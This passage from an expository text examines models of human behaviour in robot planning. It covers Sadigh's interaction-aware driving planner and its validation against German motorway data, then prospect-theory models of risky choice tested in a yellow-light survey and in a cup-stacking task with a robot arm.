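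In a simplified example, the driver is cruising at 30 metres per second, and the car can move some fraction u of the way into her lane. Her reward for driving at speed v is −(v − 30)² − 10uv. The first term penalises her for leaving her preferred speed, and the second penalises speed more heavily the further the car intrudes. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives v = 30 − 5u, so the planner predicts that she will stay at 30 if the car keeps to its own lane and slow to 25 if it moves over completely. If a safe gap requires her to slow to 27 or below, the car must move at least 60% of the way across.

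A real plan has many steering and acceleration commands, and there is no neat expression like 30 − 5u for the driver's response. Trying out thousands of plans and solving the inner problem for each would take too long on a moving car. What the planner needs is the *slope* of her response, meaning how much it changes when the car changes its plan slightly. Sadigh gets this from the fact that at her best response the derivative of her reward is zero, and must stay zero as the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

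∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

In the toy example the two second derivatives are −2 and −10, so the slope is −5, as it should be. The planner can now improve its plan through repeated small adjustments that account for her reaction. This search can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Dragan lists poor local optima among the difficulties that get worse as models of people become more complex.

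The car plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes what the driver did, and plans again. Like the replanning robots in the travelling-salesman study, it can therefore correct some of its wrong predictions.

The method also assumes that the driver knows the car's plan. Sadigh argues that the plan is short enough for a driver to more or less extrapolate it from what the car is already doing. But the modelled driver never tries to influence the car in return. The model excludes drivers who speed up to make the car back off, and Sadigh concedes that it would not work well in adversarial situations.

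### Noise in the learning, none in the forecast

A poster on the project by Sadigh and colleagues describes both parts of the driver model. The car learns from the driver as if she were "noisily optimal", meaning that she makes some mistakes, but it plans as if she maximised her reward exactly.

The planner treats the other driver's response as exact because this simplifies the computation. An exact response gives it a single trajectory to differentiate. If the response were noisy, the car would have to average its reward over a distribution of trajectories every time it adjusted its plan.

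In the toy example, the noise would not change the average forecast, because with a quadratic reward the noisily rational driver's speed follows a bell curve centred on the best response. But the exact planner ignores the spread around that average. Suppose the car moves 80% of the way across, and so predicts that the driver's speed will be 26 metres per second, when it needs her to be below 27. With β = 1, the bell curve has a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres per second, and she stays above 27 about 8% of the time. With β = 0.1, she does so about 33% of the time. The exact planner treats these two drivers identically, whereas the drone described earlier, which kept its collision probability under 1%, would have rejected the manoeuvre for both.

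Sadigh lists planning with a probabilistic model, "as opposed to planning with the most probable human actions", as an important next step. The thesis also adds a safeguard by using an optimiser to search for driver actions that stay within a set distance of the learned reward function and still lead to a collision. If it finds any, the plan is unsafe for drivers who differ only slightly from the average. That distance has to come from data, and Sadigh estimates it by presenting individual people with specially chosen driving scenarios. Other engineers keep the planner's driver model unchanged and add a separate controller beneath the planner, which takes over when the other car does something dangerous that the planner did not predict.

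### Merging, blocking and backing up

The car became assertive when its reward favoured getting somewhere quickly, although nobody had programmed it to be. On the poster, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the new planner merges ahead of her, predicting that she will brake.

Sadigh also gave the car rewards for specific effects on the human driver. When the reward penalised the driver's speed, the car pulled in front of her. When it favoured the driver moving to a particular side, the car straddled two lanes so that she would go round it. When it favoured letting the driver go first at a four-way junction, the car reversed slightly, which made it safer for her to proceed according to the learned reward function. The program has no concept of signalling, though a human driver might read this as a polite signal.

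Sadigh then tested these three situations on ten people who had held a licence for at least two years. They drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and saw the road from above. In the control condition, the automated car was rewarded for speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, its reward also included a term for the desired effect on the driver.

All three effects appeared. Drivers went more slowly when the car aimed to slow them down (p < 0.0001), moved further left or right when it aimed to move them that way (p < 0.0001 for left and p < 0.001 for right), and were more likely to go first at the junction when it backed up (p < 0.0001). Sadigh compared the drivers' paths with those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly, and found that real drivers shifted clearly in the predicted direction but not by the predicted amount.

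This is decent evidence that a model learned from one driver can predict the direction in which ten others will react. It's weaker evidence that people respond optimally, because almost any sensible model predicts that drivers brake when a car pulls in front of them and go round one that blocks the way. An exact best-response model would improve on those models by predicting how hard drivers brake, but its predictions of this were imperfect.

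Dragan's overview describes the baseline as a car that treated the person as an obstacle, but the thesis compares two rewards, one with the extra term and one without. By the thesis's account, the study shows that the car can influence people when it is rewarded for doing so, but it does not measure how much a planner gains from having a driver model.

The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), addresses that comparison and reports that the car is more efficient with the driver model than when it treats the person as a moving obstacle. A summary of the work in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) goes further and calls the resulting behaviour "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". A simulator supports the safety claim least, because participants know that nobody can get hurt.

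There is also something uncomfortable about a car that gets its way by relying on other drivers to brake. The driver behind loses time, and the car's planner doesn't account for that loss unless the designers include it in the reward. Roboticists have proposed adding a courtesy term, which penalises the car according to how much worse off the other driver is than if the car had done what was best for her.

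### Probing a driver's style

One set of weights cannot fit every driver, because some never let anyone in and others are looking at their phones. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car finds out which kind of driver it is dealing with by acting and observing the reaction.

The car keeps a probability for each driving style and updates it with Bayes' rule and the noisily rational formula. The styles differ in their reward weights; a later section covers estimating β. The experiments used two styles, attentive and distracted. The attentive driver had a high weight on avoiding collisions. The researchers lowered that weight by hand for the distracted driver, rather than learning it from distracted people.

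The method is active because the car's reward includes an extra term, equal to the expected drop in the entropy of these probabilities. Suppose the car starts at 50% for each style, which is an entropy of one bit. If it stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before and it learns nothing. Now suppose it edges towards the next lane, where 90% of attentive drivers would brake but only 20% of distracted ones. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 11%. The average entropy afterwards is about 0.6 bits, so the expected drop from the nudge is about 0.4 bits. The car adds this to its ordinary reward with a weight that the designers choose, and nudges if the information outweighs the risk and other drawbacks.

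Here again, the car's model of the other driver is only partly noisy. When the car evaluates a possible nudge, it computes the exact best response for each style of driver. It uses the noisy formula only to interpret the driver's actual reaction.

In simulation, the car developed three kinds of probe: edging towards the driver's lane, braking gently in front of her, and creeping into a junction. The thesis adds a more considerate probe for finding out whether the driver beside the car is trying to merge. The car slows down and moves over to make room, and the driver reveals her intention by starting to move across.

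Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the same kind of simulator. In some runs they had to pay attention and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a mobile phone. The car's average estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures combine runs in which the car probed with runs in which it only watched. Probing moved the estimate closer to the truth for both kinds of driver, whereas in simulation, passive observation sometimes led the car to mistake one style for the other.

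The car also adapted to what it found. After edging towards a distracted driver, it returned to its own lane, and at the junction it stopped or even reversed to give her space. But it was safe only if the rest of the reward function was right. Sadigh reports in the thesis that the ordinary reward was sometimes inadequate, and that the car came dangerously close to the human driver, left the road or even collided.

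Sadigh and colleagues also point out that a probe might change the driving style it measures. A defensive driver may become aggressive after an automated car has lunged at her a few times, but the model treats style as fixed during the encounter. The study also did not examine whether people would tolerate being probed. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), which cites both of the 2016 papers, extends active probing from single people to groups.

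### A test on German motorways

All the evidence described so far comes from simulators. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt the driver model from the 2018 paper and tested it on data from real traffic. They left out the automated car and examined only whether the model drives like a person.

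Their data came from drones that filmed motorway traffic at six places in Germany. The drivers did not know about the cameras, so they had no reason to drive more carefully than usual. From 57 recordings the researchers took all 5,581 cases in which a vehicle made a single lane change to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and no feature in the reward function represents that rule.

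They fitted a separate reward function to each lane change, with four features for speed, lane position, road edges and collisions. The fitting succeeded in 3,279 cases and failed in the other 2,302. For each success they created a simulated driver, or *agent*, with the fitted weights, started it where the real driver had started, and let it drive for the same length of time. Each agent was therefore tested on the same lane change it had been fitted to, and it also had the exact future path of every neighbouring vehicle.

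| What the agent did | Number | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the real driver had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If we include the failed fits, the model reproduced about 24% of the original lane changes. The categories have an order of priority, so an agent that changed lanes and then hit something counts as a collision.

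Even the agents that did change lane left smaller safety margins than people do. *Time to collision* is how long it would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. When crossing the line, its inverse averaged 0.19 per second for real drivers and 0.47 for the agents, which corresponds to roughly five seconds and two seconds. The agents also followed more closely, 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle ahead compared with 1.05 for people. Both differences were statistically clear but small compared with the variation between drivers. The agents that stayed in lane mostly tailgated, while real drivers drift back and forth around a preferred gap.

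These are bad results for a model with such advantages. The collisions and road departures are the worst, since none of the real drivers collided or left the road. The 18.1% that stayed in lane are less serious. The researchers had selected only drivers who changed lane, but many of those drivers could reasonably have waited. A good probabilistic model might have given such a driver a 60% chance of moving over, so it could not have matched a sample in which everyone did.

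### Rationality, features or horizon

At least three parts of the model could be at fault, and the researchers varied none of them separately. The test therefore doesn't show that the model failed because drivers are not rational.

Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the features. Their best example is a driver who squeezes into the left lane fairly close to another car. The collision feature penalises an area of fixed size and shape around that car, and she drives straight into it. The fitting program can change only the weights, so it can match her behaviour only by giving collisions a low weight, as if she cared little about them. The agent inherits this weight. Moving left would still take it into the penalised area and so has no benefit under its reward function, so it stays in its lane and runs into the vehicle in front.

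In this example, an agent trained on a careful driver's behaviour drove recklessly. The driver probably judged the gap by closing speed, since a car two metres away that is pulling ahead is less of a threat than one thirty metres away that has stopped. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend a feature based on time to collision. They doubt that more data would help, because it would only improve the weights, and the current feature would still measure the wrong quantity.

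The speed feature also caused problems. It penalises any departure from a driver's desired speed, which the researchers took to be her highest recorded speed. In 97% of the failed fits, they found strong signs that the program was moving towards rewarding such departures, but they found none in a sample of 100 successful fits. The assumptions about control may have contributed. During fitting, the model let drivers set their speed directly, so a driver who took several seconds to accelerate would have seemed to prefer going slowly. The agents in the driving test controlled their acceleration instead, so they used their weights under different rules from those used to fit them.

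The *planning horizon*, how far ahead the agent looks, seems at least as suspicious as the features. Like the original planner, the agents looked five steps ahead, but each step was one frame of 25-frame-per-second video, so they looked only 0.2 seconds ahead. At the average speed in the recordings, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. Under the test's limit on sideways acceleration, an agent with no sideways motion could shift only about 3 centimetres to the left in 0.2 seconds. Braking as hard as the limits allowed would have shortened its path by about 13 centimetres.

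A driver pulls out to overtake a lorry because in ten seconds she will be past it. Siebinga and colleagues give the example of a driver who joins a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a lorry further on. Every moment of the manoeuvre looks bad until the benefit arrives, and that benefit lies beyond a planning horizon of 0.2 seconds. An agent that plans only 0.2 seconds ahead also has little to gain from braking to avoid a collision until it is nearly too late.

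The researchers acknowledge the short horizon as a limitation and leave longer ones for future work. The obvious experiment would extend the horizon to several seconds with the same four features, then hold the horizon fixed and swap in a feature based on time to collision. Until someone does this, their explanation that the features are at fault is plausible but unproven. The original planner also relies on the claim that a driver can guess the car's whole plan, which becomes less believable as the horizon gets longer.

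The agents were exact maximisers, with weights fitted by assuming that drivers are noisily rational. The test therefore directly evaluates the exact best response that Sadigh's car relies on, and only indirectly evaluates noisy rationality. A direct test of noisy rationality would measure how much probability the fitted model gave to what each driver actually did.

Adding noise to these agents would probably not have helped. Random errors drawn afresh every fraction of a second mostly cancel out, so the agent would wobble in its lane instead of moving steadily into the next one. Drivers behave much more like an agent that chooses noisily between whole manoeuvres, such as overtaking or staying put.

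The test also demands more of the model than the planner does. Vehicles stayed in view for about 14 seconds on average, roughly 70 times the agents' horizon, so small errors had time to build up. Sadigh's car needs a forecast for only a few steps before it takes new observations. Siebinga and colleagues accept that a controller might stay safe with a poor driver model, and they did not test a controller. But a forecast that is accurate for only 0.2 seconds is of little use to a car deciding whether to pull out at 30 metres per second.

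### Better fits to natural driving

Learning rewards from real traffic can work better than this. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recordings from American highways and modelled driving as a choice between whole manoeuvres. In their model, a driver imagines several trajectories, such as staying in lane or moving left at various speeds, anticipates how each would turn out, and picks one with a probability given by the noisily rational formula.

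The choice set is now a short list of generated trajectories, so the intractable integral becomes an ordinary sum. The program no longer has to assume that the recorded path was better than all nearby paths, which Huang and colleagues doubt is true of real driving. However, if a driver does something that the generator did not propose, the sum has no term for it.

Huang and colleagues compared a model that gave each driver a personal reward function with one that gave all drivers the same function. The personal model matched people's driving significantly more closely, and both models beat the other methods tested. Accuracy fell only slightly when the rewards were applied to situations outside the training data. They also found it critical to predict how surrounding vehicles would respond, including how much they would slow down because of the driver's own move. This supports the central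 idea of Sadigh's planner, since human drivers also seem to expect others to slow down for them.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show together that longer horizons and noisy choice work better, including in their roads, features and number of demonstrations per driver. They also measure success differently. Huang and colleagues score how close the model's trajectory comes to the human one, and Siebinga and colleagues warn that such scores can miss disastrous errors. A predicted path that clips a car in the next lane may be only half a metre from the path the driver took, so it would score well on distance even though it predicts a crash.

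Siebinga and colleagues found the same weakness in another well-known planner of this type. The planner learned its rewards from American highway data, but its developers reported only average squared errors. Siebinga and colleagues also cite Naumann and colleagues, who compared reward functions across driving scenarios and found that the suitable ones differed substantially. A reward that explains lane changes may therefore explain little about driving at junctions, and a failure on German motorways doesn't show that every model that learns rewards from driving fails.

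One could also drop rewards and train a network to copy drivers, which is called behaviour cloning. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, call this the black-box approach, and use "grey box" for models that assume the person is pursuing something. They compared the two in a driving task and deliberately included cases in which the assumptions about the person were wrong, "as they inevitably will be in practice". This is a fairer comparison than one in which the simulated driver follows the model being tested. Behaviour cloning also needs validation. Siebinga and colleagues point to a study of deep-learning driver models in which the researchers also had to compare individual trajectories in detail, because summary scores were not enough.

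### Two people at one merge

The motorway test left out merging, where this kind of planner seems most useful. Only 3 of the 60 recordings in the German collection included a merging lane, and the researchers excluded them.

Merging is also where the best-response assumption looks most artificial. Sadigh's planner makes the car the leader and the human the follower, but when two people merge, nobody has assigned these roles. If each driver treats the other's current speed as fixed and responds to it, both may brake, then both see a gap and accelerate. People sometimes get stuck this way, in corridors as well as on roads, but usually not for long. To break the pattern, at least one of them has to signal, insist, or guess what the other is about to do.

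*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes an experiment designed to observe this directly. Nine pairs of people, with an average age of 25, shared a simulator that showed a top-down view of two lanes merging. Each person controlled one vehicle and could accelerate or brake but not steer. The two approaches were symmetrical, so the road layout gave neither driver right of way. In every condition, the vehicles would collide if both drivers kept their initial speed, so at least one had to slow down or speed up.

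Because both drivers are human, the researchers cannot program one to follow a plan and then check whether the other responds, as was possible in the earlier studies. They have to explain both drivers' behaviour at once, including how each changes course in response to the other. A model that predicts one driver well when given the other's path, as Siebinga's agents did, may be of no use here.

The experiment is small and, like Sadigh's simulator, uses a bird's-eye view and involves no danger. Its designers also chose starting positions and speeds that made it fairly clear who would go first. They left more ambiguous starts for later work, though a good prediction would help a car most in those cases.

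## Choices under risk at a yellow light and in a cup-stacking task

Under noisy rationality, people value a gamble at its average reward, as in the level crossing example. But real people often choose a certain reward over a gamble that is worth more on average. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, people tend to take a certain $100 over an 80% chance of $130, even though the gamble is worth $104 on average.

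Their 2020 paper examines what this means for robots, first in a survey about a yellow light and then with a robot arm that helps people stack cups. They keep the exponential formula but replace its reward with one from *cumulative prospect theory*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 description of how people choose between gambles.

### Perceived rewards and perceived probabilities

Prospect theory first measures each reward R from a reference point that separates gains from losses, and converts it into a perceived value:

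v(R) = R^α if R ≥ 0

v(R) = −λ(−R)^η if R < 0

With α and η below 1, the difference between 100 and 110 feels smaller than the difference between 10 and 20. With λ above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called *loss aversion*.

The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight. For gains it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and losses use the same formula with δ in place of γ. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, list the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated: 0.88 for α and η, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ = 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as 13%, a 20% chance as 26%, and a 95% chance as only 79%.

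The theory is called "cumulative" because of how it weights several outcomes. For gains, an outcome's weight is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. With a 20% chance of 105 points, the 105 points therefore get a weight of 0.26 and getting nothing gets 0.74.

The perceived reward for an action is the sum of its perceived values, each multiplied by its weight, and this reward replaces R(a) in the choice formula.

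If all five new parameters equal 1, the model becomes noisy rationality again. If only the weights equal the true probabilities, it becomes *expected utility*, as *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) notes. Expected utility averages perceived values without distorting the probabilities.

A 5% chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, but under prospect theory, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, it feels as bad as losing about $41 for certain. A driver would therefore probably pay $30 to avoid the risk under prospect theory, but would probably take the chance under noisy rationality.

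### A survey about a yellow light

The researchers surveyed 30 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant imagined returning a rental car and approaching a light that had turned yellow. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine.

The light turned red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated the probability outright, and others gave a record of earlier drivers, such as 19 red lights for 380 cars that had accelerated. Some questions had an eight-second limit and others had none. In a 2021 workshop version, Kwon and colleagues report that between 55% and 80% of people stopped in each of these eight combinations. Stopping was the better choice on average only when the probability of a red light was 95%.

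With 30 people, the lowest of these shares is hard to distinguish from chance, but 80% is not. The participants also seem to have been trying to choose well, since they picked the better option 93% of the time in other questions where one option was much better on average.

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to these choices and scored them by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the forecast shares match the actual ones and larger the more they differ. They report its logarithm, so a more negative score is better. Across all conditions, prospect theory averaged −5.7 and noisy rationality −3.3. The models did about equally well when the light usually turned red, and nearly all of the difference came from the 5% conditions. In those conditions, the fitted prospect-theory model represented drivers as overestimating both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running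 one.

The survey is based on a scenario in which an automated car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. In Kwon and colleagues' opening example, the driver speeds through, and a car relying on noisy rationality makes a dangerous turn. Their participants, however, were mostly biased toward stopping. A car that predicted they would accelerate would wait when it could often have gone, which wastes time but doesn't cause a crash. The better forecast might not change what the car does, because at least a fifth of participants accelerated in every condition. A car that kept its collision risk under 1%, as Fisac's drone did, would wait under either model.

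It is also doubtful that stopping at 5% was a mistake. The calculation includes the ticket and the late fee, but a real driver may also worry about hitting someone or dislike running red lights. Participants who brought those concerns to the imaginary junction had a good reason to stop that the model's reward function leaves out. The cup-stacking task has less of this problem because little depends on it except points.

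### Twenty points or a chance of 105

In the second task, a person and a robot arm build a tower together from five cups. The stable tower takes more work but never falls, and it earns 20 points. The unstable tower is quicker to build and earns 105 points if it stands, but it collapses 80% of the time. A collapsed tower earns nothing, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, so the unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, one more than the stable tower.

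Kwon and colleagues first put the choice to 50 people online, 14 from Stanford and 36 from Mechanical Turk. Participants knew the points but had to judge the odds from videos. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, while the unstable tower stood in one of five. 84% of participants chose the stable tower.

Noisy rationality can't produce this figure, because it never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Here it gives

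P(stable) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (21 − 20)))

At β = 2 this is 12%, at β = 0.5 it is 38%, and at β = 0 it reaches its ceiling of 50%. A negative β would give more than 50%, and β = −1.66 would give exactly 84%. But a negative β would mean that people generally prefer whatever is worse on average, and the participants in the driving survey chose the option that was better on average in 93% of the easy questions.

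The scores reflect this ceiling. Noisy rationality scored −1.3 on the online choices, close to the score of about −1.4 that a 50–50 forecast would get, so the fitting program had pushed β almost to zero. Prospect theory scored −8.7, which corresponds to a forecast within about one percentage point of the true share.

The ceiling matters most when the options are nearly equal in reward, because people's other concerns can then easily change their choice. Losing one point out of 20 is trivial for the person, but the consequences of a wrong forecast for the robot don't depend on that point, since the robot and the person may reach for the same cup.

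### Reaching for the same cup

To test whether the forecast mattered in practice, the researchers had ten members of the Stanford community build towers with a real seven-jointed Fetch robot arm. Each person did ten practice trials in random order, half with a robot that used noisy rationality and half with one that used prospect theory, and then one recorded trial with each robot. The instructions encouraged participants to score as many points as they could.

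People built the stable tower in 75% of the recorded trials. The robot with the noisily rational model started on the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to back off and replan. With the other robot, people finished significantly faster and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance.

Kwon and colleagues treat the distance as a measure of safety, because interference forces the arm into longer movements. This measure is indirect, and the evidence for the difference is weak. They report p < 0.05, but with ten people their t statistic of 2.24 is just below the usual two-sided threshold of 2.26. The result for completion time is stronger, with a t of 2.89.

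On seven-point scales, participants rated the prospect-theory robot as significantly more efficient. Their preference for working with it was only marginally significant (p < 0.07). It also scored higher for enjoyment and for understanding and predicting their choices, but these differences were not significant. One participant complained that the other robot "tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

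The laboratory study shows that predicting the right tower helps, but a robot with a much simpler model, one that only recorded what most people build, would also have started on the stable tower. The noisily rational robot acted decisively even though its forecast was close to a tie. With the same human model, it might have avoided many of the clashes by waiting a moment to see where the person's hand was going.

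"Better" here also means faster. The stable tower earns fewer points on average, so a robot that speeds up building it does not necessarily raise the team's score.

### Three parameters for one percentage

In both the survey and the online cup study, Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favours the more flexible model. Noisy rationality has one adjustable parameter and is a special case of the prospect-theory version, which has six, so a well-fitted prospect-theory model can never do worse than noisy rationality on the training data.

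The cup task has no losses, so λ, η and δ have no effect on it. That leaves three parameters, α, γ and β, to fit a single percentage. With α = 0.88, γ = 1 and β = 0.85, for example, the model gives the stable tower a probability of 84%, and many other combinations do the same. A follow-up simulation of the yellow light shows the same flexibility. The researchers kept the chance of a red light at 95% and varied how many simulated drivers accelerated. Prospect theory could still fit the drivers when most of them accelerated, but noisy rationality could not.

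The reported significance tests don't settle the matter either. The test for the 50 online participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it compares 30 draws of the parameters from the fitting program rather than people. If so, its tiny p-value shows that the fitting was consistent, and running the program for longer would lower the p-value further without adding participants.

The paper's appendix contains a fairer test. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with a two-minute limit. In each game, the player saw two versions of a maze with the same walls but different rewards, and knew only that she had a 95% chance of being in the first version and a 5% chance of being in the second. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game, then used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Prospect theory predicted these moves better (p < 0.05).

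Two of the choices from the mazes are especially informative. Here they are alongside the cup task, with the option that Tversky and Kahneman's original parameter values would favour:

| Choice | Higher average reward | Original prospect-theory values favour | What people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for certain, or a 20% chance of 105 | Gamble, 21 against 20 | Gamble | 84% took the certain 20 |
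| 2 for certain, or a 5% chance of 25 | Certain 2, against 1.25 | Gamble | 12 of 17 gambled |
| At least 0.9, or 1.6 with a 5% risk of −8.4 instead | Gamble, 1.10 against 0.91 | Safe option | 15 of 17 played safe |

With the original parameter values, the theory predicts both maze choices correctly but gets the cup task wrong. It exaggerates small chances, which makes the unstable tower more attractive, worth about as much as 22.8 certain points. If γ stays at 0.61, the theory favours the stable tower only when α is below about 0.81. The fitted model can lower α that far, but its prediction then depends on how sharply the value of points levels off, because the distorted probabilities still make the unstable tower more attractive.

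The middle row gives the best reason to go beyond ordinary risk aversion, which cannot make a 5% chance of 25 better than a certain 2. The gamble does look better if players treat the 5% chance as 13%. At least ten of the 17 players must have made both this gamble and the cautious choice in the last row, a mixture that prospect theory was designed to explain. However, the sample is small, and if all 17 players had chosen by coin toss, 12 or more would have gambled about 7% of the time. The time limit may also have led players to choose the option with the largest number.

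### Caution or mistake

Kwon and colleagues call the choice of the stable tower suboptimal, which is true if the aim is to maximise the average score. But a tiny amount of risk aversion is enough to reverse the ranking, without any distortion of the odds. If R points are worth R^0.97 to a person, which is almost linear, then 20 points are worth 18.28 and a 20% chance of 105 points is worth 18.26. The stable tower then has the higher reward, so the 50% ceiling applies to the unstable tower instead, and noisy rationality can account for the data.

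A curve this slight would produce a large majority only if people chose almost without noise. At 0.97 the two towers differ by only about 0.02, so β would have to be near 95 to reach 84%. At 0.88 the curve is more pronounced, and the β of 0.85 given earlier is enough with true probabilities.

The experiment therefore refutes the claim that people choose noisily according to *average points*, but not noisy rationality with a different reward function. The experimenter sets how many points participants will receive, but not how much each extra point matters to them.

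Some participants may have had good reason to think that the stable tower was worth more points on average. The unstable tower was worth more only if it stood more than 19% of the time (20/105). It actually stood 20% of the time, and nobody can distinguish 19% from 20% by watching five videos. In the laboratory, people learned the odds by building, and someone who tried the unstable tower four times had a 41% chance of seeing it fall every time.

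The preference for the stable tower is hard to explain as ordinary risk aversion. Economists usually apply expected utility to a person's total wealth, so risk aversion has little effect on small gambles. If the points were dollars, someone with $10,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, would still prefer the unstable tower. Risk aversion can explain a preference for the stable tower only if people evaluate the 20 points separately from everything else they have. Economists disagree about whether evaluating gambles this way is a preference or an error.

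Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, argued that much of what prospect theory describes comes from mistakes in handling complicated options. He asked people to value gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. People made the same characteristic misjudgements about both, even though the mirrors involve no risk.

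Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, objected that a confusing design had produced the result. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions, and the equivalence between gambles and mirrors came from these participants. In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea answered that among the remaining quarter the effect disappears in the median but remains in the mean.

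The largest recent study comes down closer to preference, with reservations. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and compared three ways of detecting poor choices:

- Checking whether people had misunderstood the options did not attribute their caution with small stakes to error. But the same check missed a substantial share of the choices that were clearly wrong in riskless tasks.
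- Asking people how confident they were pointed to error in the choices that showed *no* such caution.
- Comparing gambles with riskless counterparts, which is Oprea's method, attributed the caution to error.

Among people who understood that the riskless tasks were riskless, most of the resemblance between the two kinds of task disappeared, but caution in the real gambles remained. So confusion seems to account for much of the evidence that caution is an error. People may still make some other mistake that none of the three methods detects.

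A robot that only has to stay out of the way can ignore this dispute, because it needs to predict which cup the person will reach for, not judge whether the choice is a good one. The dispute matters if the robot is choosing which tower to propose, because it should suggest the stable tower to someone who dislikes risk but might point out the odds to someone who has misjudged them. Whether behaviour alone is enough to distinguish the two cases is part of the more general problem of inferring what people want.

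### Later models of risk in driving and robotics

Researchers have since combined prospect theory with other limits on human reasoning. In driving and similar settings, the outcome of a person's risky choice depends partly on what someone else does. In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2021) model people who distort risks and reason only a limited number of steps about each other. They use the model to predict behaviour and to infer people's rewards from their behaviour.

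Another approach models the time it takes to decide. In a *drift-diffusion* model, evidence for each action builds up noisily until it crosses a threshold, so the model predicts when a driver will react as well as what she will do. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) lets the threshold and the speed of accumulation depend on the driver's sensitivity to risk, and reports accurate predictions of emergency manoeuvres in a driving simulator. When a car's planner has to predict whether someone will brake within the next second, a forecast of the timing could help more than a better estimate of how many people brake eventually.

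In several of the new models, the robot has to learn each person's attitude to risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* (Smith and Zhang, 2025), a software agent works out its partner's attitude while they interact. In simulation, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner.

The same two researchers also tested what happens when the robot misjudges a person's attitude to risk, with 38 people who each played seven risky pursuit games. They describe the study in a short paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They made participants cautious or bold by telling them that penalties were likely and large, or unlikely and small, and paired each participant with a robot that expected either the right attitude or the opposite one. When the robot expected the wrong attitude,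 teams completed fewer tasks and earned less, and people trusted the robot less as the games went on. Adding a model of risk attitudes can therefore hurt the team if the robot cannot identify those attitudes reliably. The study does not show whether a robot that expects the wrong attitude does worse than one that assumes plain noisy rationality.

Tung and colleagues found a similar trade-off when a robot learns a reward function from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians, and each action can lead to several outcomes, including a rare collision. When the simulated users judged these risks as prospect theory describes, a learner that assumed they judged by average reward made worse decisions than one that also estimated their distortions, probably because the simpler learner treated their exaggerated fear of rare events as part of how bad a collision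 is. But when the users did judge by averages, the simpler learner did best, since the other learner's extra parameters only made learning harder. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show which kind of user is more realistic.

In *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested only ten people. Each participant held a handle attached to a robot and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either helped by moving straight ahead or pushed the handle to the left. A screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%, and before each reach participants could relax or brace against it. Five participants braced nearly all the time, even when a push was unlikely, while the other five braced more often as the probability rose.

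Lin and colleagues fitted prospect theory to these choices and compared it with a logistic regression, a standard statistical curve for yes-or-no outcomes. The two fitted about equally well, and the estimates of how people distorted probabilities changed a lot with the starting values of the fitting program. If bracing takes a fixed amount of effort and prevents a failure with probability p, its average benefit rises in a straight line with p, and putting that into the choice formula gives exactly a logistic curve. For the five people who adjusted to the odds, the logistic regression is therefore equivalent to noisy rationality with undistorted probabilities, which makes the comparison more favourable to noisy rationality than it looks. On their fitted curves, these five became more likely to brace than not when the chance of a push reached about 48% to 57%.

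For some of those who always braced, the same formula fits only if the effort counts as a benefit, as if they liked bracing for its own sake. Their comments after the experiment suggest a simpler explanation, which neither model includes. One told the researchers, "I trust myself more than the robot, so I always compensate in advance."

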